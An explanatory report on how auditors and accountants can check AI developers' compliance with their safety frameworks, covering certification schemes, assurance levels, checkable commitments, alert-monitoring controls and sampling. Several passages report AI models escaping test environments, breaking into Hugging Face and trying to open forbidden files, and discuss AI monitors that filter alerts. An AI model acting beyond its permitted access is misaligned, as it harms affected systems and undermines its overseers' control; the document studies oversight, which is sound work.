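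AIUC-1 covers the behaviour of individual AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as changing a customer's booking. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the standard in 2025. Sensiba (2026), announcing its own accreditation, explains that AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, while an accredited auditor inspects production code, settings and logs. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard, certification also involves a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. A certificate can cover just one platform, as does the one KPMG (2026) announced in August for aIQ Capture after more than 900 technical tests.

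In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC formed a partnership. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the product as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The pairing makes sense because SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls and AIUC-1 adds risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions that make an agent misbehave. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of *business risk* from AI systems and agents. Business risk is a sensible concern for a company buying a customer service agent, but it is a poor guide to the severe risks to the public that safety frameworks address.

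AIUC has an obvious conflict of interest because it writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance on certified agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this conflict to that of the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a fair point for harms the insurance covers, but it has little force for a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed any policy's limits. Vendors also choose their own auditors and decide which of their agents to submit.

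Companies already present these certificates as proof of safety. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accountants, announced that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. Schellman did the audit, and its chief executive has warned that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Schellman (2026) said in February that it collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC does the technical tests and issues the certificate. A reader of Fieldguide's announcement could easily conclude that Schellman had judged the agents to be safe, though its part of the work doesn't support that judgement.

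### Reviews designed for safety frameworks

The accounting standards apply to any subject matter, ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems, and AIUC-1 covers individual agents, so none of them specifies how to check a developer against its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe how to do this in a compliance review and propose three versions of the review, which a company can combine.

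| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, and interviews with staff | Also direct observation of daily work, and technical evidence such as system logs and model tests |
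| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of controls drawn from the framework | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fell short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
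| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The reviewer might grade each commitment as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Both kinds of grade are judgements, so most reviews that follow this design would contain an opinion on compliance. The proposed design covers what a review should contain, and the accounting standards govern how an accountant reports on it, so a company could also use the design with agreed-upon procedures and leave out the grades.

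The minimalist version is cheap and exposes few secrets, and the authors think leading developers could manage it on a first attempt. But it is nearly worthless as a public document. The reviewer reads charts and minutes that show how the company intends to behave, but the public learns only that a review took place. This version is also the most likely to mislead, because an announcement that a famous accounting firm has "reviewed" a company's safety framework sounds like approval and does nothing to correct that impression.

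The middle version is much better, mainly because it includes staff interviews. A reviewer who asks an engineer about the last release may learn that the approval meeting lasted four minutes. However, the middle version gives the public only the overall result, while selected customers, industry bodies and government agencies get a private summary. Even the comprehensive version keeps the detailed results private. A developer could use the middle version's methods and still publish the summary.

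The choices also depend on each other. Homewood and colleagues note that an AI evaluation firm adds little if the reviewer may look only at high-level documents. They also worry that shared responsibility could become unclear when several firms work together. Under ISRS 4400, which covers findings-only reports, an accountant may use an expert for some of the steps, such as a chemist to measure toxins in a grain sample, but the accountant remains solely responsible for the findings. An accounting firm could use an AI evaluator in the same way to rerun one of a developer's model tests.

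### Open-ended evaluation by experts

Experts in an open-ended evaluation start from a question, such as whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. They choose their own tests, follow up odd results and drop approaches that aren't productive. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was also open-ended, although it started from Anthropic's written argument.

This freedom is the main advantage over agreed-upon procedures, in which nobody looks for problems that aren't on the list. But the results are harder to check. Under ISRS 4400, different reviewers carrying out the same steps should get equivalent results, whereas two teams of evaluators with the same model and the same three weeks might try different attacks and disagree about the danger.

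The experts end with whatever conclusion they think the evidence supports, often about a single danger. Such a conclusion can come close to a safety opinion, so a developer that wants to avoid one has to define the question carefully, for example by asking for test results and criticisms but no view on release.

No long-established professional standard governs who may rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues point to AEF-1 as the first set of standards for evaluating the most advanced AI. It requires that an evaluator's payment not depend on the outcome. They find that developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

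### How much confidence a report deserves

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much time and access an auditor gets and by what the audit can detect.

- **AAL-1** typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditor can send prompts to several versions of it and switch off some safeguards, but takes the company's statements about itself largely on trust. The work can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. It can't reveal a gap between the company's documents and its actual practice.
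- **AAL-2** takes months. The auditor reads records of decisions, interviews staff from several departments and repeats some of the company's own tests. Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results should come to light, but a sophisticated fraud might not.
- **AAL-3** lasts for years and gives auditors access to every model, along with continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything that worries them.
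- **AAL-4** assumes that the company is actively trying to deceive. It includes unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware, and is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty.

The paper estimates, with what it calls great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

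The reports in this section fit the AAL scale only roughly. A findings-only report has no level, because it contains no overall conclusion to be confident about. A minimalist compliance review uses much the same company documents as AAL-1 but includes no tests of the model. An AIUC-1 certificate is closer to AAL-1, since it involves many tests of a single system. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, or a compliance review with staff interviews, is closer to AAL-2 in checking whether people follow the rules, though the accountant may never examine a model. Open-ended evaluation can be at AAL-1, or at AAL-2 if the experts get months and much deeper access. ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to place because it covers the company's routines, not the behaviour of its systems.

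Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", a term ISAE 3000 also uses. A reader who sees only the phrase can't tell whether it means an accountant's conclusion about a developer's paperwork or an evaluator's AAL-1 conclusion about the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

A higher level doesn't turn a conclusion about process into one about safety. Each level has a sample conclusion. In the AAL-1 sample, the auditor found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the AAL-2 sample, the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. The samples for the top two levels are about undisclosed training runs and compliance with a limit on computing power. None of the four is a conclusion that a system is acceptably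 safe. An auditor could be almost certain that a company obeyed its limit on computing power without knowing whether the limit was low enough.

### Matching the report to the purpose

For a public report on whether a developer followed its framework, the best choice is probably an opinion on compliance, with the detailed findings attached. The opinion gives ordinary readers an independent judgement on whether a lapse such as a late approval matters, and the findings give specialists the detail they need to disagree with it. Findings alone are better when the report has only a few users and they can help choose the steps the reviewer performs, or when the framework is so full of phrases like "may consider" that the reviewer has no suitable criteria for an opinion.

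A company can also commission more than one kind of report. ISRS 4400 and the PCAOB standard allow an accountant to put findings in the same document as other work, as long as readers can clearly tell them apart. A developer might pair an accountant's opinion on its procedures with an open-ended evaluation of its models by experts.

| Purpose | Kind of report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
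| Tell a board or regulator whether staff followed a few specific rules | Agreed-upon procedures | Whether the exceptions matter, and whether these were the right rules to check |
| Give the public a judgement on whether the developer followed its framework | Reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, using the middle or comprehensive design for compliance reviews | Whether the framework is strong enough |
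| Get a cheaper first judgement on the same question | Limited assurance under ISAE 3000 | The same, with a higher risk that the reviewer missed a failure |
| Show that security controls are well designed | SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether they work in practice |
| Meet the accord's commitment on controls operating as intended | An opinion on operation over a period, modelled on SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the company intended enough |
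| Show that the company manages AI in an organised way | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How any particular model behaves |
| Reassure business customers about one AI agent | AIUC-1 certificate, paired with SOC 2 | Severe risks to the public, and the company's other systems |
| Find out whether a model has a particular dangerous ability | Open-ended expert evaluation | Dangers nobody asked about, and whether the company keeps its promises |

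## Turning safety commitments into steps that can be checked

Companies write safety frameworks in ordinary prose, and a reviewer can't check a commitment until somebody has turned it into specific steps. For example, Anthropic commits to "promptly investigate" staff reports that the company may have broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. If an investigation began three weeks after a report, one reviewer might call that prompt and another might record an exception, so the result would depend on which reviewer Anthropic hired.

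### The drafting rule

Under ISRS 4400, a reviewer may accept findings-only work only if they can describe the steps and findings "objectively, in terms that are clear, not misleading, and not subject to varying interpretations". IAASB lists verbs that usually pass: confirm, compare, agree, trace, inspect, inquire, recalculate and observe. It also lists wording that may cause trouble:

| Wording to avoid | Problem | What to write instead |
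|---|---|---|
| "Audit", "review", "assurance" | Readers may think the reviewer reached a conclusion | "Inspect the approval form" |
| "We certify", "we verify", "we have ensured" | Implies an opinion | "We compared the two dates and found..." |
| "Material", "significant" | People disagree about what qualifies | A number, or a list of what counts |
| "Evaluate", "test", "discuss", with no detail | Nobody could repeat the step | Which records, which people, what questions |
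| "In our view" | Suggests that the finding is not a fact | The fact alone |

The IAASB's example of a bad step is "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable". An AI developer's equivalent might be "review the safety tests to determine if they were adequate". A usable version would be "For each model released in 2026, inspect the final test report and compare its completion date with the release date." Two reviewers following this step would get the same answer, but it no longer covers whether the tests were adequate, and more careful wording would not change that.

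The rule applies only to reviewers who report findings without giving an opinion. A reviewer who gives an opinion on compliance still needs suitable criteria, and "promptly" isn't suitable until someone defines it.

### Choosing the document

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, so the company and its reviewer have to agree which one the review covers. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses regulations such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework. Anthropic's promised yearly review covers only the voluntary policy. That policy sets risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, while the company assesses cyberattack risk under the compliance framework. A review could therefore find no problems with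 the voluntary policy and leave out cyberattacks almost entirely, in a year when Anthropic's models got out of test environments.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and uses the newer document to explain how its practices fit the law.

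### Sorting real commitments

The commitments below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Commitment | Can a reviewer check it? | How, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every 3–6 months | As written | Compare publication dates |
| OpenAI assesses its framework at least every 12 months | As written | Inspect the dates of the assessments |
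| Anthropic's leaders "promptly" share risk decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Once somebody defines a term | A number of days |
| OpenAI puts access to unreleased model parameters under "regular review" | Once somebody defines a term | An interval, and what a review includes |
| OpenAI does not deploy a model that exceeds acceptable risk unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" | Only by judgement | A standard for "sufficiently" |
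| If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it requires "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Only by judgement | A standard for "strong" |

Even simple commitments take some care to turn into checks. If a reviewer reads "every 3–6 months" literally, a Risk Report published ten weeks after the last one is an exception, though nobody would object to an early report. Anthropic also promises to share each unredacted report with at least 200 employees. A reviewer can count the names on an access list, but that doesn't show that anyone opened the report.

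These frameworks use "material" and "significant", two words IAASB warns about, at important points. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog entry within 30 days of a material update. The deadline is easy to check, but OpenAI could avoid an entry by deciding that a change was immaterial. A workable definition of "material" might cover any change to a threshold, a deadline, a required approval or the list of risks.

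A deadline can also start when the developer makes a judgement. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. If it took four months to make that determination, it could still publish on time. A reviewer should report both when Anthropic began using the model internally and when it made the determination.

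Whoever defines a vague term should do so before the reviewer opens the records. A company that knows its slowest notice to the board took nine days will be tempted to define "promptly" as within ten days. The report should therefore include each definition, who proposed it, and when the company and the reviewer agreed to it.

Numbers don't always make a commitment checkable. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Nobody can check a record to find out how many deaths a model will contribute to next year. xAI's older threshold of a hundred deaths has the same problem.

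When a commitment calls for judgement, a reviewer can sometimes check for a document instead. OpenAI undertakes to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. A reviewer could check whether the document existed before release and whether it listed any such conditions. This is useful because a company that writes down its reasons in advance will find it harder to invent better ones after an accident. The reviewer should report only that the document existed and contained a list, since "We reviewed the risk justification" would sound like agreement with it.

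Some sentences commit a company to very little. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, so it would comply even if it consulted none. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations. It could drop a safeguard, report the change, and still comply with that clause.

Developers can reasonably defend loose wording on the grounds that exact rules go out of date. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy set specific numbers, such as 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities during tests. In 2024 Anthropic replaced several of them with general requirements, explaining that particular methods may become outdated. In 2026 it stopped listing specific controls for future levels of capability, which it had found "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument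 a developer should be able to make. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In version 3.4, the firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, which makes the most important promises the hardest for an outsider to check.

A developer could keep its test methods flexible and still be exact about dates, approvals and recipients. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, includes light testing each time "effective compute" doubles and, with some exceptions, a full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months. These triggers are much easier to check than "regular" testing, though METR doesn't present the template as its recommendation. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training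 with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both increases it ninefold. Two reviewers might estimate the efficiency gains differently, so even this trigger needs an agreed formula.

### How common vague commitments are

The best numbers come from Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the basis for each score.

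Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the weakness isn't due to the difficulty of the science. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. There the median was 20%, and the best practices combined would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, even though promises about governance are among the easiest to turn into steps that can be checked. A reviewer can establish whether a company has a risk officer and whether that person signed a form.

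A company could lose marks either for promising nothing on a subject or for promising something unclear, so these scores don't measure vagueness alone. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgement. But they did find that most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

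The scores date from 2025, and several of the frameworks have changed since. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since the February 2026 rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also updated their frameworks. So the 2025 ranking is a poor guide to which developer is clearest today, although the Future of Life Institute's summer index found similar phrases in the newer texts.

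### Worked example: the 24-hour alert

Suppose an invented developer makes this commitment: "Every high-severity monitoring alert is reviewed by a person within 24 hours." It seems checkable as written.

Now suppose the monitoring software raises a high-severity alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The engineer on call opens it at 5.30 p.m. on Saturday but doesn't record a decision until 9 a.m. on Monday. A reviewer who counts opening the alert as reviewing it gets 23½ hours and a pass. Another, who counts the decision as the review, gets 63 hours and an exception. A third, who also counts the decision but includes only office hours, gets zero hours and a pass.

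The company and reviewer could settle these disputes with the following definitions:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Alert | Any record that the monitoring software creates, in training, testing, internal use or public use, before any person or AI system filters it |
| High-severity | Rated "high" or above at any time, even if somebody later lowered the rating |
| Person | A named employee or contractor on the on-call list |
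| Reviewed | The person opened the activity log behind the alert, then recorded a decision and a reason |
| Clock | Starts when the software creates the alert and stops when the person records the decision; nights, weekends and holidays count |
| Records | The monitoring system's alert log, the case system's decision log, the access log and the on-call list |
| Full list | Every high-severity alert created from 1 January to 30 June, including alerts that staff merged, closed or deleted |
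| Exception | A decision after more than 24 hours, no decision, a decision by someone off the on-call list, a decision without first opening the activity log, or a missing record |

The definition of an alert has to cover AI filtering because developers already use it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system at OpenAI in which reviewer models examine another model's reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can then decide whether a case needs human intervention. This may be a sensible way to handle many warnings, but if "alert" means only what reaches a person, a company could meet the 24-hour commitment while its AI filter dismissed the most serious cases. A developer that wants to count only the alerts that pass the filter should say so in the commitment, and the reviewer should report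 how many the filter removed.

The rule on severity stops an engineer from avoiding a missed deadline by changing an alert to "medium" in the twenty-third hour. Merged alerts need a rule too. If forty alerts come from one incident, one decision can cover them all, provided staff linked each alert before its deadline passed.

The company and reviewer can also agree on a tolerance, as long as the description of the step includes it. IAASB's model reports show why this is worth doing. In one of them, the reviewer compares 37 contracts with the amounts paid and finds differences in 26, all of which management attributes to a small rise in sales tax. In another version, the two sides agree in advance to ignore differences of up to $100. For alerts, a tolerance of two minutes would cover small differences between computer clocks, but six hours would turn the 24-hour promise into a 30-hour one.

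The finished steps, with invented findings, might look like this:

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Observe an engineer extract all high-severity alerts for the period from the monitoring system, and record the search used | The extract contained 412 alerts. |
| Compare the alert numbers with those in the separate system that sends messages to on-call staff | Three alerts in the messaging system were missing from the extract. Management told us that staff had deleted them as duplicates. We found no record of a decision on any of the three. |
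| For each alert in the extract, recalculate the time from its creation to the recorded decision | For 406 alerts the time was 24 hours or less. For four it was between 25 and 63 hours. Two had no decision. |
| For each decision, compare the name with the on-call list, and inspect the access log to see whether that person had opened the activity log first | All 410 names were on the list. In 17 cases the access log had no entry for the person before the decision. |

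A reviewer might apply the last two steps to a sample of alerts instead of all 412. Either way, another reviewer with the same records should get the same numbers. The reviewer attributes the explanation for the deleted alerts to management and still counts the three as exceptions. The 17 decisions by people who hadn't opened the log are probably the most worrying result, and a reviewer who checked only the time limit would have missed them.

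These steps don't cover whether the decisions were right or whether 24 hours is fast enough. To see what its newer monitoring would have caught, OpenAI replayed an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Business Today, the alert in the replay came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A person who took the full 24 hours to respond might have had little more than six hours left to stop the break-in. In a separate incident in September, someone at OpenAI began looking at an alert three minutes after it appeared.

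### When the company picks only easy commitments

ISRS 4400 forbids reviewers from accepting steps they know were chosen to bias readers. But if a developer asks only for checks on publication dates, the reviewer may not spot the bias, since each step is sensible on its own. The IAASB suggests comparing the steps with the written requirements they come from. If the reviewer publishes that comparison, readers can see what the steps leave out.

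The report should therefore include a table of every commitment in the framework, marked tested or untested, with the reason. Here is part of one for the invented developer:

| Commitment | Status | Reason or definition |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every high-severity alert within 24 hours | Tested | Definitions in the appendix |
| Managers tell the board promptly about serious incidents | Tested | "Promptly" means within three days; agreed on 4 January, before the reviewer saw any records |
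| Outside experts test any model that crosses the cyberattack threshold | Untested | The company concluded that no model had crossed it; the reviewer did not check that conclusion |
| Managers do not retaliate against staff who raise concerns | Untested | The company refused access to personnel files |
| The company reduces risk to an acceptable level before release | Untested | No objective criteria |

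The reviewer should compile the table from the framework itself, because a company that supplies the list can leave out an awkward promise before anyone has to mark it untested. Anthropic's yearly review, for example, is to cover its policy's "main procedural commitments", but the policy doesn't list which ones are main.

If nobody tested a commitment, the reader needs to know whether the company refused access, the wording was too vague, the work cost too much or the situation never arose. "Out of scope" isn't an adequate reason, since it only repeats that the commitment wasn't tested. A total such as "30 of 40 commitments tested" is also easy to inflate by splitting one simple promise into five rows.

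The company might also drop a step after seeing bad early results. The IAASB requires the company and reviewer to agree to such changes in writing, but generally lets the reviewer decide whether to mention them in the report. For a public report, the engagement letter should require the reviewer to list all originally agreed steps that were later changed or dropped, with the reason for each.

### When the company rewrites its framework first

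Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline. In July 2026, it reduced the group entitled to see fully unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Both changes may have been sensible, but a reviewer who checked old conduct against the new wording could miss a breach of the old rule.

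A reviewer should judge each event by the version in force on that day. This can get complicated, as Anthropic had five versions of its policy in force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. For each change that affects a tested commitment, the report should give the old and new wording, the date and the company's reason. For events after the change, it should also give the result under the old wording, where the reviewer can still work it out. For example, the report might say, "There were no exceptions under the six-month rule, but there would have been two under the three-month rule, which the company replaced in March." A reader can then decide whether the company fixed a bad rule or got rid of an inconvenient one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation without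 a log of changes.

Some records of changes to safety commitments are already public. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of many versions of its safety policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) from August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, so a reviewer of OpenAI would need the company's internal version history.

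The reviewer should check internal manuals as well as the framework, because a manual may define the framework's terms. Without changing its 24-hour promise, our invented developer could immediately improve its record by setting its monitoring software to rate fewer alerts as high-severity. To reveal this, the report should give the number of alerts at each severity level by month and the date of any change to the rating rules.

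### When the list of cases is incomplete

In the IAASB's model report on contracts, the reviewer gets a list of 125 contracts from management and picks out the 37 worth more than $25,000. None of the listed steps checks whether management's list is complete. The finding that all 37 went through competitive bidding would still be accurate if management had left out a contract that did not.

The same thing could happen with alerts through carelessness. OpenAI monitors its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards), its evaluations and its staff's use of the coding tool Codex. If an employee extracted only the Codex alerts, the list would look long and complete but omit the September incident, which happened during training.

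The report should state who produced the list, which systems it came from, what search they used, how many cases it contains and anything they excluded. It should also describe how the reviewer checked the list against a second source that the same people couldn't easily edit, such as the messaging system in the worked example. If there was no second source, the finding should begin "Of the 412 alerts on the list that management gave us", and the report should state that the reviewer did not check whether the list was complete.

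## Testing the controls and reporting what failed

Even when a step has an exact definition, a reviewer can test it thoroughly or barely at all. If a developer promises that a person reviews every high-severity monitoring alert within 24 hours, one reviewer might ask the head of monitoring whether staff meet the deadline, while another might recalculate the times from the logs. Both might write "no exceptions", so readers need to know which test the reviewer used.

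### Four kinds of test

Asking staff about a control is the weakest way to test it. The head of monitoring may mistakenly believe that staff meet the deadline because she hears only about the alerts that somebody brings to her. Her answer helps the reviewer learn how the work is done and where to look, but without other evidence the reviewer can report only that she gave it. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed or overly automated reports on data security controls may rely too heavily on such answers.

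Inspecting records is better because they cover the whole year, including the nights and weekends when no reviewer was in the building. The reviewer opens the logs for a set of alerts and compares the times. But people can fill in a form after the event, so a time the computer recorded is stronger evidence than a date somebody typed.

Observing means watching the on-call engineer handle alerts as they arrive. The reviewer might see her close each one after eight seconds, which the log would record as a prompt review. Observation is therefore better evidence than records about how staff do the work. It is weaker evidence about whether they did it all year, because people are more careful when watched and the reviewer may see only one afternoon.

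The strongest test is to redo the step. For the deadline, the reviewer recalculates each response time from the original logs. For the decision, an expert reads the activity log behind an old alert, decides what to do without seeing the engineer's answer, and then compares the two answers. For a model test, the expert runs it again and compares the scores. Redoing a step takes more work than other tests, and a mismatch isn't always an error, because two competent people can disagree about an alert.

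The test also has to fit the claim. To establish that the control exists, a reviewer can inspect the on-call list and watch one alert reach the engineer. To judge whether it is well designed, the reviewer has to consider what would happen if everybody followed it. Suppose the software raises about 50 high-severity alerts a day, each takes 20 minutes to review properly, and one engineer is on call. That is nearly 17 hours of work a day, too much for one engineer, so the control exists but can't work. To establish that it worked throughout the year, the reviewer needs evidence from the whole year, usually a sample.

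### What a clean sample can prove

Fifty alerts a day is about 18,000 a year. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 of them at random and finds that a person reviewed each one within 24 hours. Many of the other 17,940 could still have been reviewed late.

To see how many, let *p* be the share of all alerts that staff reviewed late. The chance that one random alert was on time is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random alerts were all on time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives:

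*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a sample of 60 alerts, the upper limit is 4.9%, or about 880 late reviews in the year. The true number could well be zero, but the sample can't rule out 880 at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Alerts tested | Late reviews found | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Late reviews this would mean in 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% | about 2,030 |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | about 880 |
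| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | about 1,380 |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% | about 180 |

The equation for the row with one late review is slightly longer because it adds the chance of finding exactly one failure to the chance of finding none. For a sample with no failures, the reviewer can estimate the result by dividing three by the number tested. With 60 tested, this gives 5%, close to the exact figure.

The total number of alerts hardly affects the percentage. A clean sample of 60 gives a limit of about 4.9% whether it comes from 18,000 alerts or 1.8 million, although in the larger group that could mean as many as 88,000 late reviews. The formula applies only if the reviewer chooses at random from a complete list. It doesn't apply if the company picks the 60 cases, or if the reviewer takes the most recent 60 because they are easy to find.

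A failure rate of a few percent might be tolerable for invoices, where each mistake costs little and someone can correct it later. But an alert might be the only warning that a model has got out of its test environment, so missing even one could be grave. If staff failed to review just one of the 18,000 alerts, a random sample of 60 would have a 1 in 300 chance of including it, and a sample of 299 would have about a 1 in 60 chance. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to test 17,100 alerts, and testing all of them would take little more work.

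The reviewer can easily test every case against the deadline, because the company's systems already record the time of each alert and each decision. A short program can compare all 18,000 pairs in seconds. The reviewer should write or check the program, then work through a few dozen cases by hand to catch errors such as a misread time zone. Testing every case removes the uncertainty from sampling, but it doesn't find alerts that are missing from the log, and it can't determine whether an engineer made the right decision.

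Judging the decisions takes an expert, who can't read 18,000 activity logs, so sampling is still useful. The expert should read every alert in the most dangerous category and a random sample of the others. If 40 alerts involved a model reaching a system outside its test environment, the reviewer might report on all 40 and, separately, on 60 chosen at random from the rest. The arithmetic above wouldn't work for a combined figure of "100 alerts tested", because the 40 weren't chosen at random.

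The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to ask about sampling before they hire an accountant. Readers of a public report also need to know how many cases were on the full list, how many the reviewer tested, and how the reviewer chose them.

### Reporting an exception

An exception in a report should have enough detail for a reader to judge how much it matters. Here is an invented entry for the 24-hour promise:

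| Item | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Number tested | 60 alerts, which we chose at random from a list of 18,000 |
| Number failed | One. An engineer recorded a decision after 71 hours. |
| Cause | Management told us that the on-call engineer was on leave and had no replacement. The on-call list had only his name for that weekend, and the leave records had him as absent. |
| Severity | The alert concerned a model's attempt to open a file it had no permission to read. According to the log, the system blocked the attempt. |
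| Company's reply | It now puts two engineers on every shift, starting on 14 October. |
| Whether we checked the fix | We inspected the lists for the next four weeks, and every shift had two names. We did not test whether reviews have been on time since. |

The last two rows have to be separate because the company's reply is only its own account of what it did. The earlier questions about the control also apply to the fix. The second name on the list is evidence that the fix exists, and it would probably have prevented this lapse, but only a later test of new alerts can establish that it works. If the company made the change a week before the reviewer finished, there may be too few new alerts to test, and the reviewer should then leave the exception open and return to it in the next report.

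The cause of the failure affects how far the reviewer should look. If nobody was on call that weekend, other alerts from the same two days were probably late too, and the reviewer should check all of them. The report should list those extra cases separately, because the reviewer chose them expecting a higher failure rate. If the reviewer instead draws another 60 at random and finds nothing wrong, the report should give the result as one failure in 120, since reporting only the second batch would be misleading.

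Some controls can't be tested because the event that triggers them never happens. If a company promises to tell its board within a day of a model's theft and nobody steals one, the reviewer should not count that control among those with no exceptions. Alternatively, the company could run a drill, and the reviewer could report how long the message took to reach the board.

Many reports shorten all of this to "no material exceptions". The phrase is nearly meaningless unless the reviewer says how many exceptions would be material. If the threshold is 5% of alerts, staff could review 900 of the 18,000 late without a material exception. The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim. If one review in a sample of 60 was late, the sample rate is 1.7%, but the upper limit on the true rate is 7.7%, so the reviewer can't confidently say it is below 5%. A sample of 25 with no late reviews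 would also be too small to show that.

A percentage alone isn't enough as a threshold, because one late review could matter more than 500 others. A better threshold might be "more than 1% of reviews late, or any late review of an alert in which a model had acted outside its test environment". The company and reviewer should agree on the threshold before testing begins, and the report should include it along with the exceptions that fell below it, so that specialists can dispute the choice.

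### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that somebody did the tests. In 2026 the start-up Delve faced allegations that accountants had signed hundreds of data security reports without real testing. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and similar checks. It quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

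The accuser is a former customer who writes under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. Some were drafts that already contained the test results and the auditor's conclusion, though the customer hadn't yet described its own company. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve gave customers minutes of board meetings that never happened, and marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

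According to DeepDelver, all 259 reports that were supposed to cover whether controls had worked over a period stated that the same four controls could not be tested, because nothing had happened to trigger them. Apparently, none of the 259 companies had had a security incident, made a significant change to its key staff or lost a customer. For the staff changes, the words "no exceptions noted" came just before the statement that the control had not been tested. Another of the four controls was having insurance against cyberattacks. The reports gave the result that no cyber incidents had occurred, although a reviewer could have tested that control by reading the insurance policy.

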